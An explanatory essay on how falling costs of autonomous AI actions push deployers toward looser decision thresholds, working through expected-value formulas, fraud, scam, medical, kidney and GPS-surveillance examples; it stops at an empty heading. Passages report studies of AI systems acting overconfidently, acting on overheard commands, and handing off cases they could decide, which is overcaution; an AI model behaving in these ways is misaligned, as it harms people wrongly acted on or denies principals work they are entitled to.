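# How cheaper autonomous actions shift deployers toward looser decision thresholds

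## What a decision threshold is and what an autonomous action costs

A decision threshold is the level of confidence a system must reach before it acts. Any organisation that lets an AI system act without asking a person first has one, whether somebody chose it or it came as a default setting. A low threshold makes the system act on many cases that don't call for action, while a high one makes it fail to act on many that do.

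In economic theory, decision thresholds should fall as AI gets cheaper, because an organisation has less reason to wait for strong evidence when one more action costs almost nothing. The number of wrong actions could then rise even as the systems become more accurate. It is hard to establish whether this happens in practice, because other things also change when actions get cheaper, and some of them also lead to more mistakes.

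### An agent that blocks payments

Online shops can use software to refuse payments that look fraudulent. Stripe, which processes payments for other businesses, sells one such system, Radar. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar's AI models use hundreds of risk factors to score each payment in real time. Someone still has to decide which scores should lead to a blocked payment. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains how a business can set its own blocking threshold for one type of fraud and test the effect on its payments before applying it. Stripe also recommends testing cut-offs on past data for card authorisations, which are scored from 0 to 99. In its example, a business decides to block some payments that score only a little above 20.

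The shop here is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system and decides when it may act. Each payment is a *candidate*. The *threshold*, written p*, is the lowest probability of being right at which the deployer lets the system act. The shop converts scores to probabilities using past payments, for example by checking how often those scored 80 were fraudulent. Blocking a fraudulent payment is a *right action*, and blocking an honest customer is a *wrong action*, or false positive. A fraud that goes through is a *missed case*. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases wrong actions.

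The *base rate*, d, the fraction of all candidates that warrant action, strongly affects how bad that trade is. It is tiny for payments. Fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the total value of payments according to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025). In the EBA's joint report with the European Central Bank (ECB), the rate is 0.033% for card payments and 0.001% for credit transfers.

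With base rates like these, a very accurate system can still be wrong most of the times it acts. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, an article in an engineering newsletter, credits Stripe's system with the correct verdict on 99.9% of legitimate payments. Take a million card payments, and assume that fraud makes up the same share of their number as of their value. About 330 are fraudulent. The system wrongly refuses one in a thousand of the rest, so about 1,000. Even if it caught every one of the 330 frauds, only a quarter of its blocks would be right. (The two figures come from different streams of payments, so this is an illustration and not an estimate of Stripe's record.)

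That quarter is the *share of actions that are right*, which is easy to confuse with the threshold. The share is an average over every payment the system blocked, including those it was nearly certain about. The threshold marks the weakest case the shop was willing to block. If the average is 25%, the weakest case was probably well below that. A deployer can therefore lower its threshold a long way with little change in the average, as long as most of its actions still rest on strong evidence.

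### The four parts of an action's cost

The *marginal cost* of an action, c, is what one more action costs the deployer, excluding the consequences of error. A fall in c is supposed to lower the threshold, but c includes four kinds of spending that depend on different prices.

The shop first has to score payments to find candidates. It may then check the suspicious ones. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* describes businesses that block payments above one score and, within a chosen range of scores, ask the customer to pass 3D Secure, an extra authentication step. Manual review is another option, with its own overhead. The shop then carries out the action. Refusing a payment takes a single instruction and costs almost nothing, whereas each bomb or posted letter costs money. Last, the shop has to repair its errors by answering the angry customer, releasing the payment and perhaps winning back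 the sale.

Only the first three can belong to c. Repair is needed when an action was wrong, so it counts as part of the harm of a wrong action. Whether finding belongs to c depends on the deployer. A shop that scores every payment has already paid for finding by the time it decides about any one payment, so its marginal cost is just the check and the block. For an organisation that has to search for each new target, the marginal cost also includes finding it.

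These costs don't necessarily fall together. The cost of scoring and automated checks depends on the price of computing, while the cost of human review and repair depends on wages. A check that requires phoning the customer costs about what it did ten years ago. So when someone reports that AI has made an action a hundred times cheaper, it matters which of these costs fell.

### What AI work costs in late 2026

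Developers charge for language model use by the *token*, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. They set separate prices for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes), and they discount cached input, which is text the model processed earlier in the same job. The median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026).

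Developers have cut prices steeply since then. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) compares the prices that the two largest American developers announced between June and September 2026. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists the November prices. The table follows OpenAI's three product lines: Luna, the small model for high-volume work; Sol, the general model; and Astra, the most capable.

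| Model | Date in 2026 | Input, $ per million tokens | Output | Cached input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 30 July | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
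| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 |

For the shop, a check in which a small model reads 20,000 tokens of a customer's history and writes a 500-token verdict cost 2.3 cents at Luna's June prices and less than a quarter of a cent by late September. The last column matters most for agents, which are systems that work through many steps and use tools, because an agent rereads its own history at every step. Woolf puts cached input at 96 to 99% of spending on tokens by coding agents.

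Prices per token can be misleading, though, because newer models often use more tokens for the same job. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a standard test by the token prices at the time. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had tracked prices per token and found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the extra tokens and partly to the earlier years that Epoch AI included.

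Their result is weakest for the tasks most relevant to autonomous action. The well-measured declines are for science questions and competition mathematics. For SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software, they had only 13 data points and estimated a 4.7-fold fall per year, with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 32, which is compatible with no fall. More recent evidence on longer work comes mainly from the developers. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost by OpenAI's figures.

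Meanwhile, the most demanding work has stayed expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, the average cost across models was about $48 a task. The cost per solved task ranged from $19 to $838, with the highest figure for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the comparison. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that even the cost per hour of equivalent human work was probably rising at the frontier. He estimated that this cost ranged from 40 cents, for the cheapest models at their most economical, to $350, for OpenAI's o3 at the limit of its ability, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. He warned that the OpenAI figures might be several times too high.

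Both trends are real, but they apply to different deployers. Spotting a suspicious payment is roughly the same job every year, so the shop can buy last year's ability at this year's price, and its costs fall sharply. An organisation that keeps giving its agents harder work may pay more per action. The prediction about thresholds applies to the first kind of deployer, which repeats routine actions in large numbers.

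All of these figures are for running a model. They cover most of the finding, any checking done by a model, and the carrying out when the action is a piece of text or a command to another computer. They leave out human reviewers, anything physical, and repair. Cheaper models don't make repair cheaper, for example when a business has to win back a customer it wrongly refused. The figures can also omit some computing costs. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey that cites an average of a million tokens and 90 tool calls for realistic agent tasks, counts the time spent on outside tools and the cost of retries separately from the tokens.

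### Three ways in which wrong actions multiply

Suppose the shop starts from a million payments, of which its system rightly blocks 250 and wrongly blocks 1,000. A year later it wrongly blocks 2,000. It might have lowered its threshold. It might have kept the threshold and taken on a second million payments much like the first. Or it might have kept both, while the reviewers who used to release half of the honest payments the system flagged stopped looking properly. With invented but plausible numbers, the three cases come out like this:

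| What changed | Payments examined | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1 million | 250 | 1,000 | 20% |
| The threshold drops | 1 million | 300 | 2,000 | 13% |
| More candidates | 2 million | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Less checking of each | 1 million | 250 | 2,000 | 11% |

The economic argument predicts only the first change, a lower threshold. Outsiders can often get only a count of wrong actions, which isn't enough to distinguish this change from the other two. If they also knew how many candidates the deployer examined, they could identify the case of more candidates, where the error rate per payment stays the same. Distinguishing a lower threshold from thinner checking is harder, because both raise the error rate on the same million payments. Outsiders would need the deployer's rule for acting, or some record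 of how long its reviewers spent checking.

Thinner checking is a separate route only when the deployer still believes it is acting on the old level of certainty. A shop that knowingly stops checking, and keeps blocking payments it is now less sure about, has in effect lowered its threshold. Growth in candidates can also lower the threshold. If the new payments come from safer customers, the base rate falls and a score of 80 means fraud less often than it used to, so a shop that leaves its cut-off at 80 has lowered its threshold without deciding to.

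The most obvious effect of falling prices is also to increase the number of candidates. When OpenAI announced the July cuts, it wrote that large-scale document analysis and the sorting of customer interactions could become economical "to run broadly". Woolf reproduces figures from Vercel, a company that routes requests to AI models, in which the cost per token fell to 43% of its April 2026 level while total spending rose. Greater volume could by itself produce many more wrong actions even if the threshold stayed the same, so a rise in errors after a price cut is weak evidence about thresholds on its own.

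### Sureness, value and side harm

A deployer can become less choosy without becoming less sure, because the decision threshold is only the first of three requirements it can relax.

A deployer's decision threshold has three parts. The first is how sure the deployer must be that a candidate warrants action. The second is how valuable the target must be. A shop that once investigated only suspected frauds above €500 may go after €5 ones when checks are cheap, while requiring the same certainty about each. The third is how much side harm the deployer tolerates, meaning foreseeable harm to people other than the target. For example, the shop might correctly identify a fraudster and close the account, knowing that the fraudster's sister uses the same account honestly and will lose access to her orders.

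The harm to the sister is side harm, not a false positive, so a more accurate fraud model would not prevent it. The distinction matters far more in war. An air force that bombs the house of a man it has mistaken for an enemy commander has taken a wrong action. If it bombs the right commander knowing that his neighbours are at home, their deaths are side harm. "Right action" here means only that the target was what the deployer took it to be, not that the action was lawful or decent. Death tolls usually combine both kinds of harm, so a rising toll could result from a lower threshold, more tolerance for killing bystanders, a longer list of minor targets, or more strikes.

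## How the cost of an action sets the best threshold

Suppose a system puts the probability that a candidate warrants action at p. If the deployer acts, it spends c whatever happens. With probability p it gains B, the value of a right action. With probability 1 − p the action is wrong and does harm H, and the deployer pays a share s of that harm, from 0 to 1. Doing nothing costs nothing and gains nothing, so on average it pays to act when

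pB − (1 − p)sH − c > 0.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(B + sH) > c + sH. The threshold is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

p* = (c + sH) / (B + sH).

Each unit off c lowers the threshold by 1/(B + sH). Take a shop that gains €10 from every fraud it blocks and loses nothing when it refuses an honest customer. It should block payments that are at least 10% likely to be fraudulent if a block costs €1, and payments that are at least 1% likely if a block costs 10 cents. (A shop that does lose something keeps the sH in its formula however small c gets, which stops the threshold from falling to zero.)

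The formula has no separate term for missed cases because B already includes them. Blocking a fraud is worth what the fraud would have cost. Elkan (2001) derives the general form of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and warns that people often get these amounts wrong by measuring some from one baseline and some from another. In one of his examples, a card company can refuse a payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraud saves the x dollars and is worth another $20 because it may prevent more fraud. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance plus the 2% of the payment that the company would have earned. The company bears all of these costs itself, and c is negligible. Its threshold is about 15.5% for a $100 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 one, so it should refuse many large payments that are probably honest.

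### Cheap actions let in smaller targets

The same inequality can be solved for B. At a given probability p, the lowest value that makes a target worth acting on is

(c + (1 − p)sH) / p.

If the deployer pays nothing for its errors beyond the cost of the action, acting is worthwhile when the benefit of success is more than c/p, where c is the cost of the action and p is the probability that it succeeds. *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) describes a real case in which a charity had to decide which past donors to write to again. Each letter cost $0.68, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a gift times its likely size was more than $0.68. About 5% of these people gave, so for a person with that average chance, the likely gift had to be more than $13.60. If a letter had cost a tenth as much,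 the likely gift would have had to be more than only $1.36.

When c falls, a deployer with a mixed pool of candidates therefore starts to act on both long shots with a large payoff and near-certainties with a tiny one. Only the long shots add many wrong actions.

### Herley's scammers

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley applied this reasoning to criminals in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending a million scam emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence. Most people who reply quit before sending any money, so the scammer has to decide whom to spend time on. Herley calls the people who would eventually pay "viable" and everyone else a false positive.

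Herley uses C for the loss from a failed attack and G for the gain from a successful one, minus its cost. In the notation above, C = c + sH and G = B − c. His scammer attacks when the chance of success exceeds C/(G + C), and substituting for C and G gives the formula for p*. Scammers don't compensate the people whose time they waste, so for them s is 0 and C equals c.

Herley then restates the rule with an *ROC curve*. This is a graph of the fraction of warranted cases that the deployer acts on (tp) against the fraction of unwarranted cases that it acts on (fp), as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The curve is steep at first, when the deployer acts only on near-certainties, and flattens as weaker cases come in. Suppose the deployer loosens its threshold slightly, so that tp and fp both rise a little. With N candidates and a base rate of d, it gains G on each of dN × (rise in tp)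 new right actions and loses C on each of (1 − d)N × (rise in fp) new wrong ones. Loosening pays for as long as the gains are larger, so the best operating point is where the slope of the curve equals

((1 − d)/d) × (C/G).

When c falls, C gets smaller and G gets larger. This makes the best slope shallower, so the deployer moves along the curve towards acting on everyone. Herley writes that at a cost of zero "there's little point in restraint", and gives spam as the example.

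His main result is that the number of victims falls faster than the base rate of viable people, which he calls victim density. Suppose a scammer gains nine times as much from a success as he loses from a failure and, when shown one viable and one non-viable person, can tell which is which 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the best slope is 1 and the scammer attacks 81.8% of the viable people. If one in a hundred is viable, the best slope is 11 and he attacks 34% of them. Because there are also ten times fewer viable people, the number of victims falls by a factor of almost 24. The effect is much stronger at the lowest densities. With a gain 100 times the loss, going from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

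The probability threshold stays the same in all of these comparisons because it depends only on C and G. In the first one it stays at 10%, but how good a prospect has to look to have a 10% chance of success changes. This is Herley's answer to the question in his title. Most people find an email about a fortune in Nigeria ridiculous, so those who reply are unusually promising, and the scammer wastes less time on the rest.

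The argument depends on conversation being expensive. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan predicted in *LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that language models would take over the conversations, and that scammers would then go after a much larger pool of people with subtler stories. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) gives an idea of the cost. Squire tested ten models on a common marketplace scam, with the same model playing both seller and buyer in each conversation. The seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee of $70 (or $35 now and $35 later) and never delivers. All 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each. At that cost, a scammer who collects $35 from each success would break even if one person in about 2,300 paid. If each conversation took a dollar's worth of somebody's time, one in 35 would have to pay.

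Squire's experiment helps estimate c but not p. The buyers paid in 61% of the conversations, but they were models instructed to want the furniture, and real people may be far harder to persuade. She also left out the work of creating accounts and listings. And the experiment can't show whether real scammers have become less selective, only that they now have good reason to be, according to the formula.

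### A worked example

In this example, 100 of 1,000 candidates warrant action, so d = 0.1. The system scores each candidate. Scores for unwarranted candidates follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for warranted candidates follow the same curve shifted to mean 1.81. A right action is worth 10 to the deployer, and the deployer faces no penalty for wrong ones (B = 10, s = 0).

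This is the 90% classifier from Herley's example. The paper gives its mean as 1.18, but that must be a typo, probably two swapped digits. With that mean, a random warranted case would outscore a random unwarranted one only 80% of the time. A mean of 1.81 gives 90% and also matches the point Herley reads off his curve, where the scammer attacks 81.8% of viable people and 18.2% of the others.

When an action costs 1, the threshold is 0.10 and the best slope is 1. The deployer acts on every candidate with a score above 0.905, halfway between the mean scores of warranted and unwarranted cases, and takes about 82 right actions and 164 wrong ones. When an action costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.01 and the best slope is 1/11. The cut-off drops to −0.42, below the mean for unwarranted cases, and the deployer takes about 99 right actions and 596 wrong ones. The table adds a case with a higher cost and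 one with a lower cost.

| Cost of an action (c) | Threshold (p*) | Right actions | Wrong actions | Share of actions that are right | Deployer's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.50 | 38 | 15 | 71% | 113 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 82 | 164 | 33% | 571 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 99 | 596 | 14% | 918 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 860 | 10% | 990 |

When the cost of an action falls from 1 to 0.1, the deployer takes 449 more actions, of which 17 are right and 432 are wrong, or about 25 wrong for each right one. The deployer still gains, because the extra actions cost about 45 in total and bring in 170. The classifier and the candidates stay the same, so wrong actions more than triple only because the deployer has moved its cut-off.

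Cheap actions also make the classifier less useful to the deployer. At a cost of 1, acting on all 1,000 candidates would break even, so the whole net gain of 571 comes from being selective. At a cost of 0.1, acting on all of them would earn 900, and being selective adds only 18. If scoring the candidates cost more than 18 in total, the deployer would earn more by skipping it and acting on all of them, which would raise the number of wrong actions from 596 to 900.

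### The same rule in medicine and kidney allocation

Doctors have a version of this rule. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how likely a disease has to be before treating the patient is better than not treating them. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. B and H correspond to Herley's G and C. If a treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, it is worth giving once the disease is more than 10% likely. If the doctor counts money among the harms, a cheaper drug lowers the threshold. Pauker and Kassirer later extended the model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) to include two thresholds, between which the doctor should test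 first.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians haven't used the model widely because its thresholds usually look implausibly far from the ones doctors use. This may be partly because people don't maximise expected value. But Djulbegovic and colleagues also argue that the formula has often been misapplied. For example, someone who has had a blood clot may take a drug to prevent another. If "the disease" means the next clot, the formula counts that clot twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit of preventing it. They propose treating when the risk of another clot is greater than the harm of the drug divided by the fraction of clots it prevents. With invented figures, if a drug's side effects are as bad as a 2% risk of a clot and it prevents 80% of clots, it is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%. The corrected threshold is never higher than the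 original one. So a doctor who seems to treat too readily may be following a better formula, and so might a deployer whose threshold looks reckless to an outsider.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule in an AI system for kidney allocation. In the United States, hospitals receive offers of a dead donor's kidney in the order of a ranked list of patients. Kidneys deteriorate during this process, and nearly 30% of those recovered never reach a patient. The organisations that handle the organs can skip the list to place a kidney quickly, but this is unfair to the patients they pass over. The system estimates the probability p that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Pollack and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the list, and a cost of β to skipping the list unnecessarily. The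 expected costs are 1 − p for staying with the list and βp for skipping it, so the system should stay with the list when p is at least 1/(1 + β).

They set β at 0.5, which makes this two-thirds, so the system recommends skipping the list once the chance that a kidney will be hard to place exceeds one-third. They tested this on records of past kidneys. Among those of reasonable quality, their strongest model flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 that had not been accepted within 100 offers, and 1,870 of the 13,612 that had. About 64% of its flags were right, although it flagged any kidney with more than a one-in-three chance of being hard to place.

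If the system became ten times cheaper to run, the best threshold would stay at two-thirds, because the cost of a prediction is negligible compared with the value of a kidney, and β represents a judgement about fairness. A fall in c matters only where c is a substantial part of what the deployer would lose from a wrong action.

### What the rule assumes

The formula assumes that the system's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that one in ten of the cases it puts at 10% warrants action. A system can rank cases well without being calibrated. On the charity's data, Zadrozny and Elkan found that a standard method gave people probabilities of donating anywhere from 0% to 100%, whereas a smoothed version of the same scores ranged only from about 2% to 10%. A charity that trusted the raw scores would have written to many people whose expected donations were less than the cost of postage.

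Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that if a system overstates its chance of being right by a fixed amount, its effective threshold drops by the same amount. They also tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation, and found overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Most of the eight models were small or are now old, so the figure may not hold for current systems.

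A system can be well calibrated about the wrong question. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, give the example of a voice assistant that hears a television say "Order more milk" and places the order. The assistant may be rightly certain of the words, but p has to be the probability that it heard correctly, that the speaker was addressing it, and that the speaker had the authority to give the order. In their tests on recorded audio, adding a separate step that weighed evidence on these points cut the share of overheard speech that the assistant acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%.

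*Bellman Language Models* (2026) shows that an error in p matters only if a threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. Its example is a failed software test at Mozilla, which can mean a real fault or a random glitch. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours of work, withdrawing a good change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes 15 minutes. The choice that takes the least time on average is to ignore the failure if a real fault is less than 12.5% likely, to withdraw the change if it is more than 75% likely, and to ask in between. Estimating 30% when the true value is 50% does no harm, because asking is the best choice at both values, but estimating 80% when the true value is 70% leads to withdrawing the change when asking would be better.

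This is awkward for deployers with cheap actions. A threshold of 0.5 requires accuracy on cases with roughly even odds, while a threshold of 0.01 requires distinguishing a case that is 0.5% likely to warrant action from one that is 2% likely. In 200 cases, those rates would produce on average one and four that warrant action, so telling them apart reliably takes a lot of data. Pollack and colleagues handle this uncertainty by using their simpler, more transparent models to decide a case only if the 99% confidence interval for p lies entirely on one side of the threshold. That left 6.5% of kidneys for further review.

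The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so acting on one doesn't change the odds or the payoff for the next. Real cases often affect one another. A shop that refuses the same honest customer three times may lose them for good, and Herley notes that a scammer's prospects get worse when rivals target the same victims. A single flaw in a model can also produce the same mistake in thousands of cases. The average result might still be what the formula predicts, but a very bad month would be much more likely.

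Finally, the formula assumes that the deployer optimises and cares only about the average result. Herley doubts that scammers do. Suppose each attack costs $20 and succeeds one time in 1,000. A scammer with $10,000 can afford 500 attacks, and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. (Herley applies the odds for the weakest target worth attacking to every target, so he overstates the danger.) This scammer should set a much stricter threshold than the formula gives. But at 2 cents an attack, the same $10,000 pays for 500,000 attacks, and the scammer has little reason to be so cautious. For a deployer that was short of money, a fall in c can therefore lower the threshold by more than the formula predicts.

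A deployer can also fail to optimise by leaving the decision to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models a choice between acting and handing the case to a person, and estimated how accurate each model had to be before it acted half the time. The estimates ranged from 53% to over 100%, which means that some models would hand over most cases even if they were always right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its estimate. Telling one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking for help only raised the share of cases in which it made the better choice from 62% to 64%. When it could also reason at length before deciding, the share was 79%. If stating the cost of errors barely changes a model's choices, there is little reason to expect its threshold to follow a fall in the price of computing.

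### If the classifier improves as costs fall

AI systems usually get better as they get cheaper. The best threshold doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier, so in the example it still drops from 0.10 to 0.01 when c falls from 1 to 0.1. But a better classifier can leave fewer unwarranted cases above that threshold. The next table gives the number of wrong actions in the same example with Herley's two stronger classifiers, which rank a random warranted case above a random unwarranted one 95% and 99% of the time.

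| Classifier | c = 1 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 164 | 596 | 860 |
| 95% | 111 | 405 | 727 |
| 99% | 45 | 164 | 377 |

In this example, if the classifier improves from 90% to 95% while the cost falls tenfold, wrong actions still more than double, from 164 to 405. The classifier has to reach 99% to keep wrong actions at 164, and right actions then rise from 82 to 99. A second tenfold fall in cost raises wrong actions to 377.

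A better classifier can lead to more wrong actions even when costs stay the same. Suppose that only one candidate in 100 warrants action and that a deployer loses about as much from a failure as it gains from a success. Out of 100,000 candidates, a deployer with the 90% classifier would take about 50 right actions and 30 wrong ones, because few cases look strong enough to act on. With the 99% classifier, it would take about 590 right actions and 115 wrong ones. A larger share of actions are right, but almost four times as many people suffer a wrong one, because the better classifier makes it worthwhile to act much more often.

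Cheap actions also give the deployer less reason to pay for a better classifier. In the main example, improving the classifier from 90% to 99% is worth 238 to the deployer when an action costs 1, but only 47 when an action costs 0.1. The people on the receiving end benefit more from the improvement when actions are cheap. It spares 432 of them a wrong action when an action costs 0.1, compared with 119 when an action costs 1.

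## Who pays for wrong actions

In the worked example, the deployer bore only the cost of carrying out a wrong action, and the figures excluded effects on everyone else. Now suppose each wrong action does 5 units of harm to the person it affects (H = 5). Everything else stays the same, so 100 of 1,000 candidates still warrant action and a right action is still worth 10. *Total welfare* is the value of the right actions minus the cost of all actions and all the harm, whoever bears it. The table compares deployers that bear none, a fifth or all of the harm.

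| Share of harm borne (s) | Cost of an action (c) | Threshold (p*) | Right actions | Wrong actions | Deployer's payoff | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 82 | 164 | 571 | −250 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 99 | 596 | 918 | −2,060 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.18 | 70 | 89 | 451 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 82 | 164 | 628 | −30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 47 | 26 | 263 | 263 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 52 | 36 | 335 | 335 |

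A deployer that bears all the harm from wrong actions lowers its threshold only slightly when actions get cheaper. When c falls from 1 to 0.1, the threshold drops from 0.40 to 0.34, because most of the deployer's loss from a wrong action is the 5 units of harm, which stays the same. At the lower threshold, it takes about six more right actions and ten more wrong ones. The right ones bring in about 57 units and the wrong ones do about 49 units of harm, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile even though most of the extra actions are wrong.

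Because this deployer's payoff equals total welfare, loosening its threshold improves both. Had it kept its old threshold, total welfare would have risen from 263 to 328 because each action cost less. Loosening the threshold adds about 7 more. This total treats a unit of harm to a stranger as equal to a unit of gain for the deployer. The ten extra victims might object to that, especially if they aren't compensated. A fine paid to the state gives the deployer the same incentive as damages paid to the victim, but leaves the victim no better off.

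The deployer that bears none of the harm gains 347 from the same fall in cost, while the people it wrongly acts on lose another 2,160. Its *private threshold*, which is best for the deployer, is far below the *social threshold*, which is best for total welfare. The social threshold is (c + H)/(B + H), the usual formula with s = 1. As c falls, the gap between the two thresholds widens only from 0.30 to 0.33, but it contains many more unwarranted candidates because it moves to lower scores, where most of them are. The deployer takes 138 more wrong actions than it would at the social threshold when c is 1, and 560 more when c is 0.1.

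The middle rows may be the most realistic, since few deployers bear all the harm or none of it. A deployer that bears a fifth of the harm does slightly more good than harm when an action costs 1, but slightly more harm than good when an action costs 0.1. The law and the classifier are the same in both cases, and the deployer makes more money at the lower cost. In this example, a tenfold fall in cost reduces total welfare unless the deployer bears about a third of the harm or more.

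The private and social thresholds can also differ because B, the benefit of a right action, can be different for the deployer and for society. A scammer's gain is the victim's loss, so his "right" actions add nothing to total welfare. Other deployers receive only part of the benefit they create. If a right action is worth 10 to society but only 4 to the deployer, and the deployer bears all the harm of its errors, its threshold at a cost of 0.1 is 0.57. It then takes 32 right actions, when the best number for society is 52. Making such a deployer pay in full for its mistakes without rewarding it for helping others makes it too cautious.

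### When a high cost protects people by accident

A deployer that ignores the harm it does will still behave well if its actions are expensive enough. In the example, with s = 0 and a cost of 4, the threshold is 0.40, the same as a fully responsible deployer sets at a cost of 1, so the deployer takes the same 47 right actions and 26 wrong ones. Total welfare is about 44. This is much lower than the responsible deployer's 263, because each action uses three more units of resources, but much higher than −250. Only the high cost protects the people whom a cheaper version of the system would harm, so they lose that protection when the cost falls.

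Some American judges noticed this about surveillance. In the US Supreme Court case *US v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days, and prosecutors used his visits to a stash house to tie him to a drug conspiracy. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device, while Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the monitoring. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but also agreed with Alito about the length of the monitoring.

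Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation. In the terms used here, a high c kept the police from following people on weak suspicion or for minor crimes.

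Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) did. It estimated the marginal cost of each way of tracking someone, excluding equipment and later review of the data. An FBI agent's pay and benefits came to about $50 an hour. Covert pursuit by car takes five agents in five cars, so that one is always in position whichever way the suspect turns. A beeper, the radio transmitter that police used in the 1980s, reduces this to two agents in one car. With GPS, two agents spend an hour installing the device and an hour removing it, and the police pay about $40 a month for the service. Phone companies charged widely different fees for the location of a customer's phone.

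| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| Beeper and one car | $70,760 | $105 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $800 | $1.19 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

Suppose that evidence against a trafficker is worth $1 million to a police force that gives no weight to the privacy of innocent people. Tracking a suspect with five cars is worthwhile if the chance that the suspect is a trafficker is at least 18%, but with a GPS device the chance need only be about one in 4,200.

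Bankston and Soltani build on legal scholar Harry Surden's idea that a physical or technical obstacle can work like a right, and that lawmakers can add legal protection when technology removes the obstacle. They propose that a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the previous one. This threshold fits the court's decisions. The court had allowed police to track cars on public roads with beepers, which cut the cost of covert pursuit by a factor of about 2.6. GPS then cut the cost by a further factor of almost 300.

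Bankston and Soltani concede that their tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Their rule is also stricter than Alito's opinion, which accepted fairly short monitoring on public streets. Even a single day of GPS tracking would fail their test, because it costs less than a tenth as much as a day of tracking with a beeper. But the rule might be too lenient about technologies that get cheaper gradually. If AI costs keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a court that compared each year's system with the last might never find a tenfold drop, even though costs would fall at least 125-fold over three years.

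### Why cost is a crude safeguard

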